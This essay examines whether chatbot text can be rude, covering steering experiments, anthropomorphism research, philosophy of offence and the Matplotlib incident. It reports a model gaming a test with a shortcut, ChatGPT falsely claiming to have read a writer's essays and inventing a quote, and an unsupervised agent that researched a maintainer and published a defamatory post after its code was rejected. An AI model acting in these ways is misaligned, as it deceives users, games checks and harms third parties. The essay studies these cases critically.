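Kwon's results are still relevant to thoughtless rudeness. If a friend understood that the man wanted appreciation and criticised the birdhouse anyway, we would think the friend inconsiderate. Qwen2.5-3B had the information it needed for a considerate reply and often failed to use it. It is less clear whether the model understood the man's wish and disregarded it. The probe did not test whether the model expected the criticism to hurt. Steering also suppressed criticism that users had explicitly requested, which fell from 77 to 7 per cent of replies in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent in another. The steered models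 behaved as if everyone wanted praise, so steering did not make them more considerate towards people who asked for the flaws in their work before publication.

A similar design could test whether a model aims to offend. Researchers could have a model write the same harsh sentence in two situations, one in which its task is to improve a proposal and one in which a company has secretly told it to discourage applicants. A probe that distinguished the two, even for new wordings and new tasks, would be detecting more than tone. Researchers would then have to alter the direction the probe had found and see whether the model's later choices changed, for instance whether it stopped inventing needless paperwork. Kwon's work suggests this second step is harder. For a third pair of intentions, wanting support rather than a solution, the probe succeeded but steering did no better than adding random directions.

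### Asking a model why it was rude

After ChatGPT wrote each line in the parking disputes, Tantucci and Culpeper asked it to explain the line so they could study "the moral reasoning behind each response". It explained one sarcastic line by saying that the speaker, C, could either escalate or justify himself, and that he justified himself in "the projected reply". It also wrote "get a grip" for the woman who had actually said "Excuse me", and explained that bystanders often step in to calm a conflict.

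These explanations are fluent and partly sensible. They support the view that ChatGPT was writing for a character, since they describe what C would do and never what ChatGPT wanted. But they are poor evidence of how ChatGPT arrived at the lines. To explain a line, the model runs again with that line in its input and writes what would plausibly follow a request to explain it. A linguistics student could write much the same commentary from the transcript alone. If a different model gave the same explanation for the same line, that would be good reason to think the explanation depended on the transcript and not on access to the process that produced the line.

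The programming test shows more clearly that written reasons can leave something out. Claude had to add up lists of numbers faster than any legitimate method allowed, but it could pass by using a shortcut that worked only for lists like those in the test. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it took the shortcut in 30 per cent of unsteered trials and in every trial when they strengthened "desperate". In the steered example they print, the model's reasoning calmly discusses formulas and shows no sign of desperation. That discussion was relevant to the solution, but it did not mention the steering, which the researchers knew was a cause. Likewise, a harsh reply could give a reasonable account of the draft's weaknesses even though suppressing "calm" had made it harsh.

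Reasoning that a model writes before its reply becomes part of the input for that reply, so it can affect the reply in a way that a later explanation can't. If that reasoning includes a plan to make the author feel small, it is far better evidence of an aim than a later apology.

Researchers can also check a model's reports against a state they created. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses steering to test whether models are aware of such changes. Its vectors stand for ordinary nouns, and come from comparing the model's activity at one noun with its average activity over many. The same approach would work for rudeness. Researchers could strengthen a vector for "angry", wait for a harsh comment on a draft and ask the model why it was so harsh. If it answered, as an irritable colleague might, that the author clearly hadn't thought about the proposal, the researchers would know that it had left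 out the anger.

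## Why people read human qualities into software

Most people who get a harsh reply from a chatbot have only its words to go on, and they may conclude that it is annoyed with them or looks down on them. Attributing human mental qualities to something that isn't human is called anthropomorphism. People did this long before chatbots existed, often with much less evidence than a sentence.

### Moving shapes and a talking box

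In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes. The viewers saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Triangles and circles have no faces, so the viewers must have inferred the fear and conflict from the way the shapes moved.

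Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, argues that people detect agents too readily because this kept their ancestors alive. Mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator wastes a little time, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal. Lisdorf extended the idea to purposes, proposing that people over-detect intention when an event is ambiguous. A curt reply is ambiguous, so on Lisdorf's account people should tend to read a purpose into it.

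The evolutionary account is plausible but very general. It predicts that people will attribute too many human qualities to machines, but not which qualities or which machines. Culture also seems to affect which qualities people attribute. Freire and colleagues describe research in which people watched humans interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those who believed more strongly in spirits in nature were more inclined to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, those with stronger beliefs were more inclined to attribute emotion, but not thought. An inherited reflex could be part of the explanation, but it wouldn't produce that difference by itself.

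Language is an especially strong cue. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which "answered" in varying beeps. The box looked nothing like a person or a familiar animal, but taking turns in a conversation was apparently enough for the infants to treat it as an agent. Freire and colleagues call the adult version of this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the experience of seeing faces in clouds. They add that the impression of a mind can be much stronger than the evidence for one, though it is not always wrong.

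### How ELIZA turned statements into questions

The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It had no model of the world and had learned nothing from data. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) uses the sentence "It seems that you hate me" as an example to explain the program's method.

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you".
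2. It tries the templates stored with that keyword. One of them, (0 YOU 0 ME), matches any sentence that has "you" somewhere and "me" later on, because 0 stands for any number of words.
3. The template splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. A second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), drops the opening words and inserts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase.

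ELIZA then printed "What makes you think I hate you". From a person, this would be a guarded answer to an accusation. But ELIZA copied "hate" from the user's sentence without looking up its meaning, and would have copied "photograph" in the same way. If no keyword matched, it printed a remark vague enough to suit almost any input, or returned to something the user had said earlier.

Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient, and that speakers go on to credit their partner with background knowledge and insight.

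In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user tells ELIZA that it is not very aggressive but doesn't want this noticed, and later that it is afraid of the user. ELIZA turned both remarks into questions. So the most famous transcript of the first chatbot already shows a user attributing hidden feelings to software, an idea that came entirely from the user.

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret one another, not as a chatbot. In 1962 he had published a short article on a program that played a board game by a simple strategy, and he was interested in its "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". By 1976 he was describing the reactions of ELIZA's users as "powerful delusional thinking". Douglas Hofstadter later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to the tendency to credit conversational software with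 more understanding than it has. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, found an original printout of the program in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running on an emulated computer of the period, so readers can now try it.

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that once a program's workings are explained plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". Later research gives little support to his prediction that people who understand a program will stop reading human qualities into it.

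### Politeness to a desktop computer

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University thought that people respond socially to computers even when they know what computers are. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate this with a phone call. If the author of a book calls to ask how you liked it, you will probably be kinder than if a stranger asks. They predicted that people would be equally tactful when answering questions on a computer about that same computer.

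In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 participants work with a text-based computer and then evaluate it on the same machine, on an identical machine or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less, as one would expect if they were being tactful. A second study of 30 people, using computers that spoke, had the same result.

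The procedure contains very little that seems human. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), followed the original scripts. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave a 12-question test, told everyone they had got eight right, and praised its own teaching. It called itself "this computer" and never "I". Participants then rated the sessions on 21 items, using adjectives such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair".

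In the original experiment, with ten people in each group, people gave the computer 5.6 when they rated it on that same machine and 4.5 when they rated it on the machine next door. Heyselaar repeated the comparison with 132 people, and both groups gave it 5.7. The original experiment had also found a telling difference in how much the two groups' ratings varied, which Heyselaar did not find.

Heyselaar concludes that people respond this way only to technology that is still new to them. The original participants used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a machine that taught and praised must have been new to them. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, supports this explanation, reporting that the effect has disappeared among people aged 18 to 29 but persists in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51.

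Another possibility is that the original difference was partly luck, since each group had only ten people. Heyselaar also suggests that today's participants may assume all computers are connected, and so might have been polite on both machines. The scores fit that suggestion fairly well, since both match the polite group's score from the original study and neither is near 4.5. But a comparison across thirty years and two countries is weak evidence, and Heyselaar recommends measuring the assumption directly.

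Even when people treat computers socially, they don't treat them quite like people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please or engage an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *Media Inequality in Conversation*, by Shechtman and Horowitz, also reports that people behave differently when talking with computers than when talking with people.

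The failed replication used a plain desktop machine, so it can't settle how people respond to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are newer and give much richer social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. If that is right, an experienced user might respond to a curt answer by changing the settings, while a new user would feel snubbed.

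Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of how their participants responded to computers. By anthropomorphism they meant a considered belief that the machine is like a person. Later researchers often use the word more broadly. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) distinguishes "mindful" anthropomorphism, which involves deliberate thought, from a "mindless" kind that people are unaware of. If the mindless kind exists, a user can feel insulted by a chatbot's remark while sincerely saying that the program meant nothing by it, so feeling insulted would be poor evidence of what the user thinks about machines.

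### Three causes, and what they predict about a curt chatbot

A theory that people respond to software automatically doesn't explain why some people read more human qualities into it than others. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes, which *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* summarises. People think of what they know about human beings when something seems human, they want to understand and predict what is in front of them, and they want company. The psychologists' theory predates modern chatbots, but each cause affects how someone will take a reply such as "I've already answered that."

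**Knowledge of humans.** Everyone knows from experience that a person who says "I've already answered that" is usually impatient or irritated. Few people can as readily explain the same words in terms of training and probabilities. The theory therefore predicts that wording will matter a great deal. "I've already answered that" should suggest irritation more strongly than "Duplicate request", although both refuse to answer again. The theory also seems to predict that people who know how language models work will think of irritation less often, if that knowledge comes to mind in time.

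People look for a motive mainly when something puzzles them or when they need to predict what will happen next. Users are therefore more likely to look for one when a chatbot snaps after twenty warm messages than when it is always brusque, especially if they have a deadline and need its help with the next page. If this is an important reason people attribute moods to software, they should do so less when a notice explains the change, for example by saying that the service has switched to short answers.

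If wanting company leads people to see a mind in software, lonely people should do so more readily. They might also be more hurt by a curt reply, because they would experience it as a rejection. But the theory is equally consistent with a lonely user hoping the chatbot is kind and making excuses for it, as people do for friends.

The last case shows a gap in the theory as applied to rudeness. All three causes make people more likely to see a mind, but none implies that the mind will seem hostile. Something about the reply must also suggest hostility. Once it does, the judgement may reinforce itself, because people who find a remark offensive tend to infer bad intent, and participants in Knobe's experiments called a harmful side effect intentional far more often than a helpful one.

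### How many people think a chatbot has experiences

Survey figures vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a representative survey in which about 20 per cent of US adults judged that sentient AI already exists. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than southern Europeans.

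More people attribute consciousness to chatbots when a survey lets them express a slight doubt. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 US adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. A rating of 1 meant that it clearly had none, and 57 per cent chose a higher number, but half of all ratings were 6 or below. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) summarises earlier surveys of this kind as showing that most participants "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious". That goes too far, because someone who answers 6 out of 100 is mainly expressing doubt.

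Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants to rate ChatGPT on twenty particular capacities. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten that concerned intelligence, including planning, choosing and deciding, but only 12 for the ten that concerned experience, including fear, guilt and resentment. So people seem much more willing to believe that ChatGPT could plan a cutting remark than that it could resent anyone. The averages don't show how people rated resentment on its own, and participants gave these ratings in the summer of 2024, when chatbots were much less capable.

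People may also treat software differently in conversation from how they describe it when asked. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that the users themselves say have none. Users did this most reliably when the systems used language and responded to what they had just said.

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied 123 South Koreans in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*. Those who used chatbots more often rated the model Claude 3 Opus as more likely to be conscious (a correlation of 0.31), as did those who knew more about language models (0.34). *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports a similar link with familiarity in a US survey.

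This is a problem for Weizenbaum's view that explanation dispels the magic, but it doesn't refute him, because participants rated their own knowledge and nobody can explain a large language model as completely as he explained ELIZA. The correlation also doesn't show that use changes people's minds, since those who already suspect that a chatbot is conscious may simply talk to it more. Still, people apparently stopped being tactful with desktop computers once they were used to them, and there is no sign here that familiarity has the same effect on opinions about chatbots.

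Believing that a chatbot has experiences doesn't necessarily make people trust it more. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice supposedly from ChatGPT. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. However, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general.

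### The wording that suggests a mind

Kang and colleagues also tested which features of a text make it seem conscious. They scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus for eight features and asked the same 123 people how conscious the passages seemed. The features reliably predicted the ratings of 82 people. Passages in which the model reflected on its own states seemed more conscious to 39 of these people, and passages in which it expressed its own emotions seemed more conscious to 35. Passages that displayed knowledge seemed less conscious to 39.

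By this evidence, "I'm getting tired of explaining this" should suggest a mind much more strongly than "The total in row 4 is wrong", although the correction might be just as unwelcome. People varied a good deal, though. Fluent writing made the text seem more conscious to one group of respondents and less conscious to another. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* adds that admissions such as "I might be wrong" and references to a personal history make readers more likely to see a mind.

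*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was instructed to use human-like wording often, and the other to use it rarely. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first averaged 4.0 and the second 3.25. Participants also wrote short descriptions of the chatbot, and a program estimated whether human pronouns, such as "she", or non-human ones, such as "it", suited each description better. A human pronoun was four times as likely to fit a typical description of the first version as a non-human one, and three times as likely for the second, so reducing the human-like wording had only a modest effect.

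The experiment changed many features together, so it can't show which of them mattered. In a separate part of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues ran 960 simulated conversations with each of four models and measured how often 14 kinds of human-like wording occurred. Only two, first-person pronouns and validation of the user's feelings, appeared in more than half of the messages from every model. For nine of the 14 kinds, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a single-question test would have missed them.

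Neither study tested rude wording, and it isn't obvious what they imply about it. A terse reply has fewer of the phrases that make software seem human, so it might come across as merely mechanical. But after an hour of "I understand how you feel," which suggests someone who cares, the user may take a terse reply as a change of heart. If so, training a chatbot to sound sympathetic could make its occasional bluntness more hurtful.

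### "I am actually reading them"

A viewer who sees fear in a moving triangle has added the fear, but chatbots often print sentences that describe a mind. ELIZA already did this when it printed that it was sorry to hear a user was depressed. In a much longer example, which Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025 and Stone and Stojnić analyse, ChatGPT praised her essay.

Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered, "by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent links, and it praised the essays. It hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram, which one essay discussed, so she asked whether it was really reading them. "I am actually reading them—every word," ChatGPT replied, and it quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written.

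Stone and Stojnić point out that ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays. Each of ChatGPT's sentences would normally report something a person had done.

| What ChatGPT wrote | What a human editor would have been doing | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| It would judge the essays by reading them. | Stating a plan, and then opening the essays | Gave a plausible answer to a question about judging essays, and then opened nothing |
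| The first essay was "stunning". | Reporting an impression formed while reading | Produced praise that suited a writer who had just shared her work |
| It was reading every word. | Reporting an activity she was aware of, or lying about it | Confirmed what the user had asked about, without having the text |
| A line about Instagram had stuck with it. | Copying the line or remembering it | Made up a line to suit an essay that mentioned Instagram |
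| It owed her an honest explanation. | Recalling what she had done and why she hid it | Wrote an explanation that was also misleading |

The explanation in the last row was that ChatGPT could usually read posts on Medium but had less access to Substack. According to Stone and Stojnić, it had not read the Medium posts either. A human editor who hadn't read the posts would know that and have to decide whether to admit it. ChatGPT was generating likely text from a conversation that contained links, questions and its own earlier assurances, and there is no sign that it checked its statements against what it had retrieved.

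The transcript gives no evidence that ChatGPT believed its statements to be false, though it is tempting to call them lies because a person in the editor's position would be lying. Stone and Stojnić connect the exchange with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them, which probably comes from training on people's ratings. They cite research showing that chatbots give warmer feedback on work a user is invested in and often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

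Anyone who believed ChatGPT's assurances would be making a different mistake from ELIZA's user, who invented the program's fear. "I am actually reading them" means that someone is reading, so a user who concludes that the chatbot has read the essays has understood the sentence correctly and trusted it. Stone and Stojnić therefore blame the system's wording for encouraging people to misunderstand what it can do.

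Criticism gets much of its force from the inference that someone has judged the work. "You clearly haven't thought about this" hurts partly because it implies that someone read the draft and found it careless. If the writer learns that the comment came from a chatbot that never opened the file, its meaning doesn't change, but the writer now knows that it wasn't based on reading the draft.

### Mistakes, figures of speech or useful guesses

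Weizenbaum came to regard attributions of understanding to ELIZA as delusions, because he had written its rules and nothing in them understood anything. Some critics extend this judgment to language models because the same human tendency produces the same impression. *AI models as consciousness attributors* makes the more careful point that the cues that persuade people can appear without the property they are taken to show. For example, "I feel hurt" makes a chatbot seem conscious whether or not it is.

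But explaining why people believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. The tendency that makes people see a predator in a bush when none is there also helps them see real predators, and people rely on the same cues of language and responsiveness when they credit one another with minds. To show that an attribution is mistaken, someone has to look at the system. That is easy with ELIZA, and it was possible with Guinzburg's essays because she knew what they said. It is much harder to check whether a model has anything like an intention.

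In other cases, people may attribute human qualities to software without believing it has them. People say that a test "found" something without thinking the test went looking. Stone and Stojnić note that Searle called such talk "metaphorical attribution". *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls attributions "ironic" if people don't mean them literally, as when they discuss a character in a novel, and "unironic" if they would stand by them when asked. The paper argues that the ironic attitude is hard to maintain toward software that companies deliberately designed to seem human.

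Peters draws finer distinctions, listing ten attitudes a person might express by saying "the chatbot is conscious." They range from pretence, through play and half-belief, to delusion. As an example of pretence, Peters notes that the company behind the companion app Replika advertises it as an empathetic friend but states on a help page that it is not sentient. A survey respondent might say a chatbot is conscious because that answer seems expected, and a member of an online fan group might say so out of loyalty. Some users imagine that a chatbot has feelings because this makes conversation more enjoyable. Others adopt the idea as a working assumption, perhaps to be safe, without judging it to be true.

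People can also hold conflicting attitudes. Peters mentions someone who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one. Peters concludes that some attributions are harmless and a few irrational ones bring benefits people couldn't otherwise get, but many are the user's own fault. That last judgement seems a little harsh on users whose chatbot has told them it is reading every word.

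People may also attribute a mental state because it helps them predict what will happen next, a use Dennett defended. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon breaks down with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy often declines in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. Their reply is fair if attributions are meant to reveal something behind the behaviour, but if they are meant only to predict it, continued success in predicting it would justify them.

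Guinzburg's exchange shows that such guesses can be tested one at a time. She assumed that anyone who had read her essay would mention Madonna or Instagram, so when ChatGPT mentioned neither, she had reason to doubt that it had read anything. The guess "It wants to please me" would have matched its replies much better, since it predicts the praise, the assurances and the apology. A description of how ratings shape replies predicts them too, without attributing a want to the software, but few people could apply it during a conversation.

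A user who thinks a chatbot has come to dislike them might stop submitting drafts because they expect it to hold the last one against them. If the service keeps no record between conversations, that expectation is wrong, and the user has given up its help unnecessarily.

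## Whether a machine's text can be rude, and who answers for it

A user can be wrong to think that a chatbot dislikes them and still be right that its reply was rude. Suppose an author pastes a draft proposal into a chatbot and asks for comments. Nobody has told the chatbot to be harsh, and it replies only, "You clearly haven't thought about this." The three accounts of rudeness disagree about that reply.

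### One reply under three accounts

If rudeness is a breach of convention, the reply is rude. People who ask for comments expect to get some, and it is bad manners to respond only with a remark about their carelessness. This account seemed odd when applied to the parrot, because nobody expects a bird to follow the rules of conversation. But developers train chatbots to follow those rules, raters mark down replies that break them, and companies use chatbots for jobs that would require a human employee to be civil. The rules therefore apply much more plausibly to a chatbot's replies than to a parrot's.

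A critic could answer that conventions bind only those whom other people can hold to them. Keshet separates a "thin" normativity, which covers any system whose output people can assess as correct or appropriate, from a stronger kind that involves accountability. A weather program can make a wrong forecast without owing anyone an explanation. If a chatbot's reply is rude only in the thin sense, calling it rude identifies a fault in the text, which a developer should fix, without accusing anyone. Many users who call a chatbot rude probably mean little more than that. But Foot treated "rude" as a condemning word, and when used this way it still describes the reply but loses most of its condemnation.

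On the disrespect account, the reply is rude only if something behind it lacks proper regard for the author. In the University of Belgrade Faculty of Law's *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, Ahmet Bilal Aytekin argues that language models can produce insulting language but cannot insult anyone, because insulting takes purpose, an understanding of the words and consciousness. Part of Aytekin's argument is that models only minimise prediction error, which repeats the redescription fallacy. A better reason for the same conclusion is that a single sentence is too little evidence of an attitude, even for an interpretationist. Anyone defending the opposite conclusion needs a system that shows apparent contempt in several different things it does.

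Aytekin also describes Luciano Floridi's "mind-less morality", under which an interactive, autonomous and adaptable system can be a moral agent without having mental states. That might justify judging a chatbot's conduct morally, but it doesn't make the chatbot disrespectful, because disrespect is a mental state and Floridi's account doesn't require moral agents to have any.

Westacott's counterfactual account depends on what the breach would indicate if it were deliberate. Keshet argues that language models do not deliberate, even those that reason at length before answering. Such a model may write several answers and choose among them, but Keshet argues that it chooses by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising the answers as competing reasons. If Keshet is right, imagining the chatbot being rude on purpose means imagining a different kind of thing from the chatbot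 that produced the text.

We have to imagine a smaller change for the chatbot than for the parrot, though, which would have to learn English. The chatbot could be the same model given the same draft, except that its reasoning text includes a plan to discourage the author with a dismissive answer. Keshet would still refuse to call this deliberation, but it is easy to describe and researchers could recognise it.

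"Concern" is the harder word in Westacott's definition. If a system cannot care about anyone's feelings, then even planned harshness doesn't reveal a lack of concern in the sense that matters. On this reading, the counterfactual account still requires an answer about the system's attitudes. The alternative is to imagine an ordinary speaker in the chatbot's place, who would clearly be showing little concern by writing that sentence on purpose. This version seems more useful for software because it separates hurtful breaches from harmless ones, such as addressing a professor as "Mr", and can be applied without first settling what the model is capable of.

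### Whether offence is fitting

Calling the reply rude doesn't settle how the author should feel about it. P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" distinguishes two stances people take towards one another. From the participant stance, we treat someone as a member of the moral community, and resentment, gratitude and anger are appropriate. From the objective stance, we treat a person or thing as something to understand and manage. We may fear or pity it, but we don't hold it responsible.

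Elizabeth Cargile Williams applies the distinction to machines in *Rage Against the Machine*, a post on the Blog of the APA. Williams gets angry at supermarket checkouts that fail to register a weight and then have an attendant check for unpaid goods, and is disturbed by ChatGPT much as one might be by a con artist. Williams doubts that these reactions are all directed at the designers, or that they are irrational when directed at the machine. But they don't make the machine responsible. In Williams's view, participant attitudes belong only in relationships where both sides can reason with each other and contest and shape the norms that bind them. ChatGPT can act out such an exchange but doesn't understand moral norms or set expectations for itself. Williams therefore proposes a third stance, between Strawson's two, in which people appraise a machine and feel some personal involvement without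 giving it moral standing. Our responses to artworks and video games may be similar.

This seems right about the one-line reply, although the premise "cannot reason with us" is weaker than it looks. Users frequently argue with chatbots about tone, and the chatbot often changes its tone and gives a sensible reason. The larger gap is that the chatbot rarely holds the user to anything, and a user who dislikes being held to something can open a new conversation. Strawson wrote of a person whom one regards objectively that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The author can dispute the chatbot's opinion of the draft, but it is doubtful that this amounts to a quarrel if the chatbot has nothing to lose by it.

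The philosopher Emily McTernan thinks that offence doesn't depend on responsibility in the first place. McTernan's handout *On Giving and Taking Offence* (2024) breaks taking offence into three parts:

1. A person perceives an affront to their social standing.
2. They feel estranged from whoever affronted them, often only for a moment.
3. They tend to withdraw in some way.

The withdrawal is usually small. McTernan's examples in the Prindle Institute interview *Taking Offense with Emily McTernan* include a raised eyebrow or an overlong silence after somebody jumps a queue or leaves a colleague out of a round of drinks. Blame, unlike offence, concerns moral wrongs. McTernan (2023) explains in *Emily McTernan's "On Taking Offence"* that we can take offence without thinking the other party blameworthy, as with online chatbots, young children and people who are innocently offensive. Whether offence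 is justified depends on how an act functions in its social setting, whatever the offender intended.

So McTernan can say that the author is entitled to take offence at the chatbot's reply, but to nothing more. It is less clear that the reply affronts the author's standing. A queue-jumper lowers the standing of the people behind them partly because everyone can see it happen and the queue-jumper's treatment of others counts. The chatbot's remark appeared on one person's screen, and most people don't think that a chatbot outranks them or could demote them. McTernan also values offence because it signals to other people that a norm has been broken or is changing, but nobody else sees the offence a person takes alone at a laptop. Her account works better when a machine's text is public, or when it repeats a slight that its reader already gets from people, such as the assumption that a woman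 can't be the surgeon.

Bennett (2024), in *Should I get angry*, a response to McTernan's book, asks how taking offence compares with alternatives such as anger and blame. The comparison matters more with software than with people, because offence and anger at a colleague are directed at the same person, whereas a user who withdraws from a chatbot may do better to complain to the company.

Aytekin defends offence on other grounds in the second part of the essay on slurs. When a model prints a racial slur, Aytekin argues, the model itself is the wrong target, but people can justifiably take offence at what the slur reveals about its data, its design and the human language it learned from. Aytekin gives three reasons:

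- **Impact:** a slur does harm whatever produced it.
- **Bias:** the model learned the slur from human prejudice, and institutions chose the data and the design.
- **Misuse:** somebody may be using the model as a weapon.

The second reason is the best. A person who objects to a slur as evidence of what a company fed into its product has the right target and doesn't need to believe that the product hates anyone. The argument from impact is weaker, because much of Aytekin's evidence comes from research on harassment by people, whose victims had reason to fear what their harassers would do next. A slur from a chatbot may hurt as badly, but we can't tell that from research on human harassers. Harm alone also doesn't make offence fitting, since people who fall on ice are hurt without being offended.

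None of these reasons easily applies to "You clearly haven't thought about this". The sentence has no history of use in oppression, and nobody is using it to attack anyone. The author might reasonably be annoyed with a company whose product is needlessly curt, as people are annoyed by a badly designed form.

### Whose intent reaches the reader

When a chatbot's text comes from somebody's wish to hurt, we can call the intent *derived*, because it belongs to the people who built, instructed or used the system. Four people may stand between the model and the reader, and they may have wanted very different things.

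Developers usually want their models to be polite. They know that a widely used model will eventually offend someone, but they don't know whom or how, so their fault is more likely to be recklessness or negligence than deliberate offense. The operator, who sets up the service and writes its standing instructions, has more control over a particular reply. An operator who secretly tells a chatbot to discourage applicants intends to discourage them, even though the model generates the words and the operator never learns the applicants' names. An operator who writes "be concise and frank" has at most risked causing offense.

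The user has the most direct influence. If someone asks for a cruel message to send to a former partner, they are responsible for the cruelty, and Aytekin is right that using a sophisticated tool doesn't make them less guilty. But a user who asks for brutal criticism of their own draft has waived the convention that the criticism would otherwise break, so there may be no rudeness to answer for.

A person who passes on generated text can be responsible for its rudeness even if they neither wrote nor requested anything harsh. Suppose a manager forwards a crushing generated reply to a trainee without reading it. The manager has not adopted its contents, as they would have if they had read it first, but the trainee still has grounds for complaint because the manager sent it under their own name without checking it. That failure to check is negligence, and it is probably the most common fault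 among people who pass on generated text.

Keshet concludes that responsibility for a model's output remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. But for any given sentence, it may turn out that none of them did enough to deserve the complaint. A court can still block a service without deciding who is responsible or whether the service meant anything. Aytekin mentions that a Turkish court blocked access to Grok, a chatbot that had generated insulting content about the country's president.

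### The matplotlib post

In February 2026, a case involving Matplotlib led people to ask who had intended what. Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An account called MJ Rathbun had submitted a small change to the code. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to work on a computer with little supervision.

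The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent, and the agent reported a 36 per cent speed-up. Willison (2026) notes that the task carried the label "Good first issue", which projects use for work suited to newcomers. Matplotlib's policy required a human who could show that they understood any new code. Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the issue was for human contributors.

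The agent looked through Shambaugh's record of contributions and published a blog post about him titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple" and an attempt to protect "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request.

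A second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), appeared under the agent's name on 11 February. Its "Counterattack" section lists writing a "scathing" post, linking to it where Shambaugh would see it, and making it a permanent public record. A note above one group of commands reads "Research the target". The lessons learned include "research is weaponizable", and the next steps include monitoring whether "Scott responds or doubles down".

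If a person had left this record, nobody would doubt that they aimed to shame him. The shaming may have been a means of getting the code accepted, but people intend their means too. An interpretationist has far more evidence of intent here than in the one-line reply about a draft, because a single goal explains several different things the agent did over two hours. Another possible explanation is that the model recognised a familiar situation, a programmer whose contribution has been rejected, and produced the kind of text that is common online in such situations. One commenter on Shambaugh's post called the result a generic "callout" adjusted to the case. This explanation fits the prose well but fits the searches and the link less well, although an agent playing an aggrieved programmer might do those things too. The agent's actions on GitHub are better evidence than its account of its motives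 in the second post, which should carry little weight for the same reason that a model's explanation of a rude line does.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes in a later post, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile or reading the post before it went up, though one sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing. The Decoder also reports that the operator neither commissioned nor read the post, and that the operator apologised to Shambaugh.

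The operator admits to a lack of supervision. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down if it was right. It also included instructions to prefer charm to cruelty and not to "be an asshole". The agent was free to edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

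Shambaugh put rough odds on what had happened.

| Scenario | Shambaugh's odds | Whose intent to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or review. | 75% | The agent's, if it can have any |
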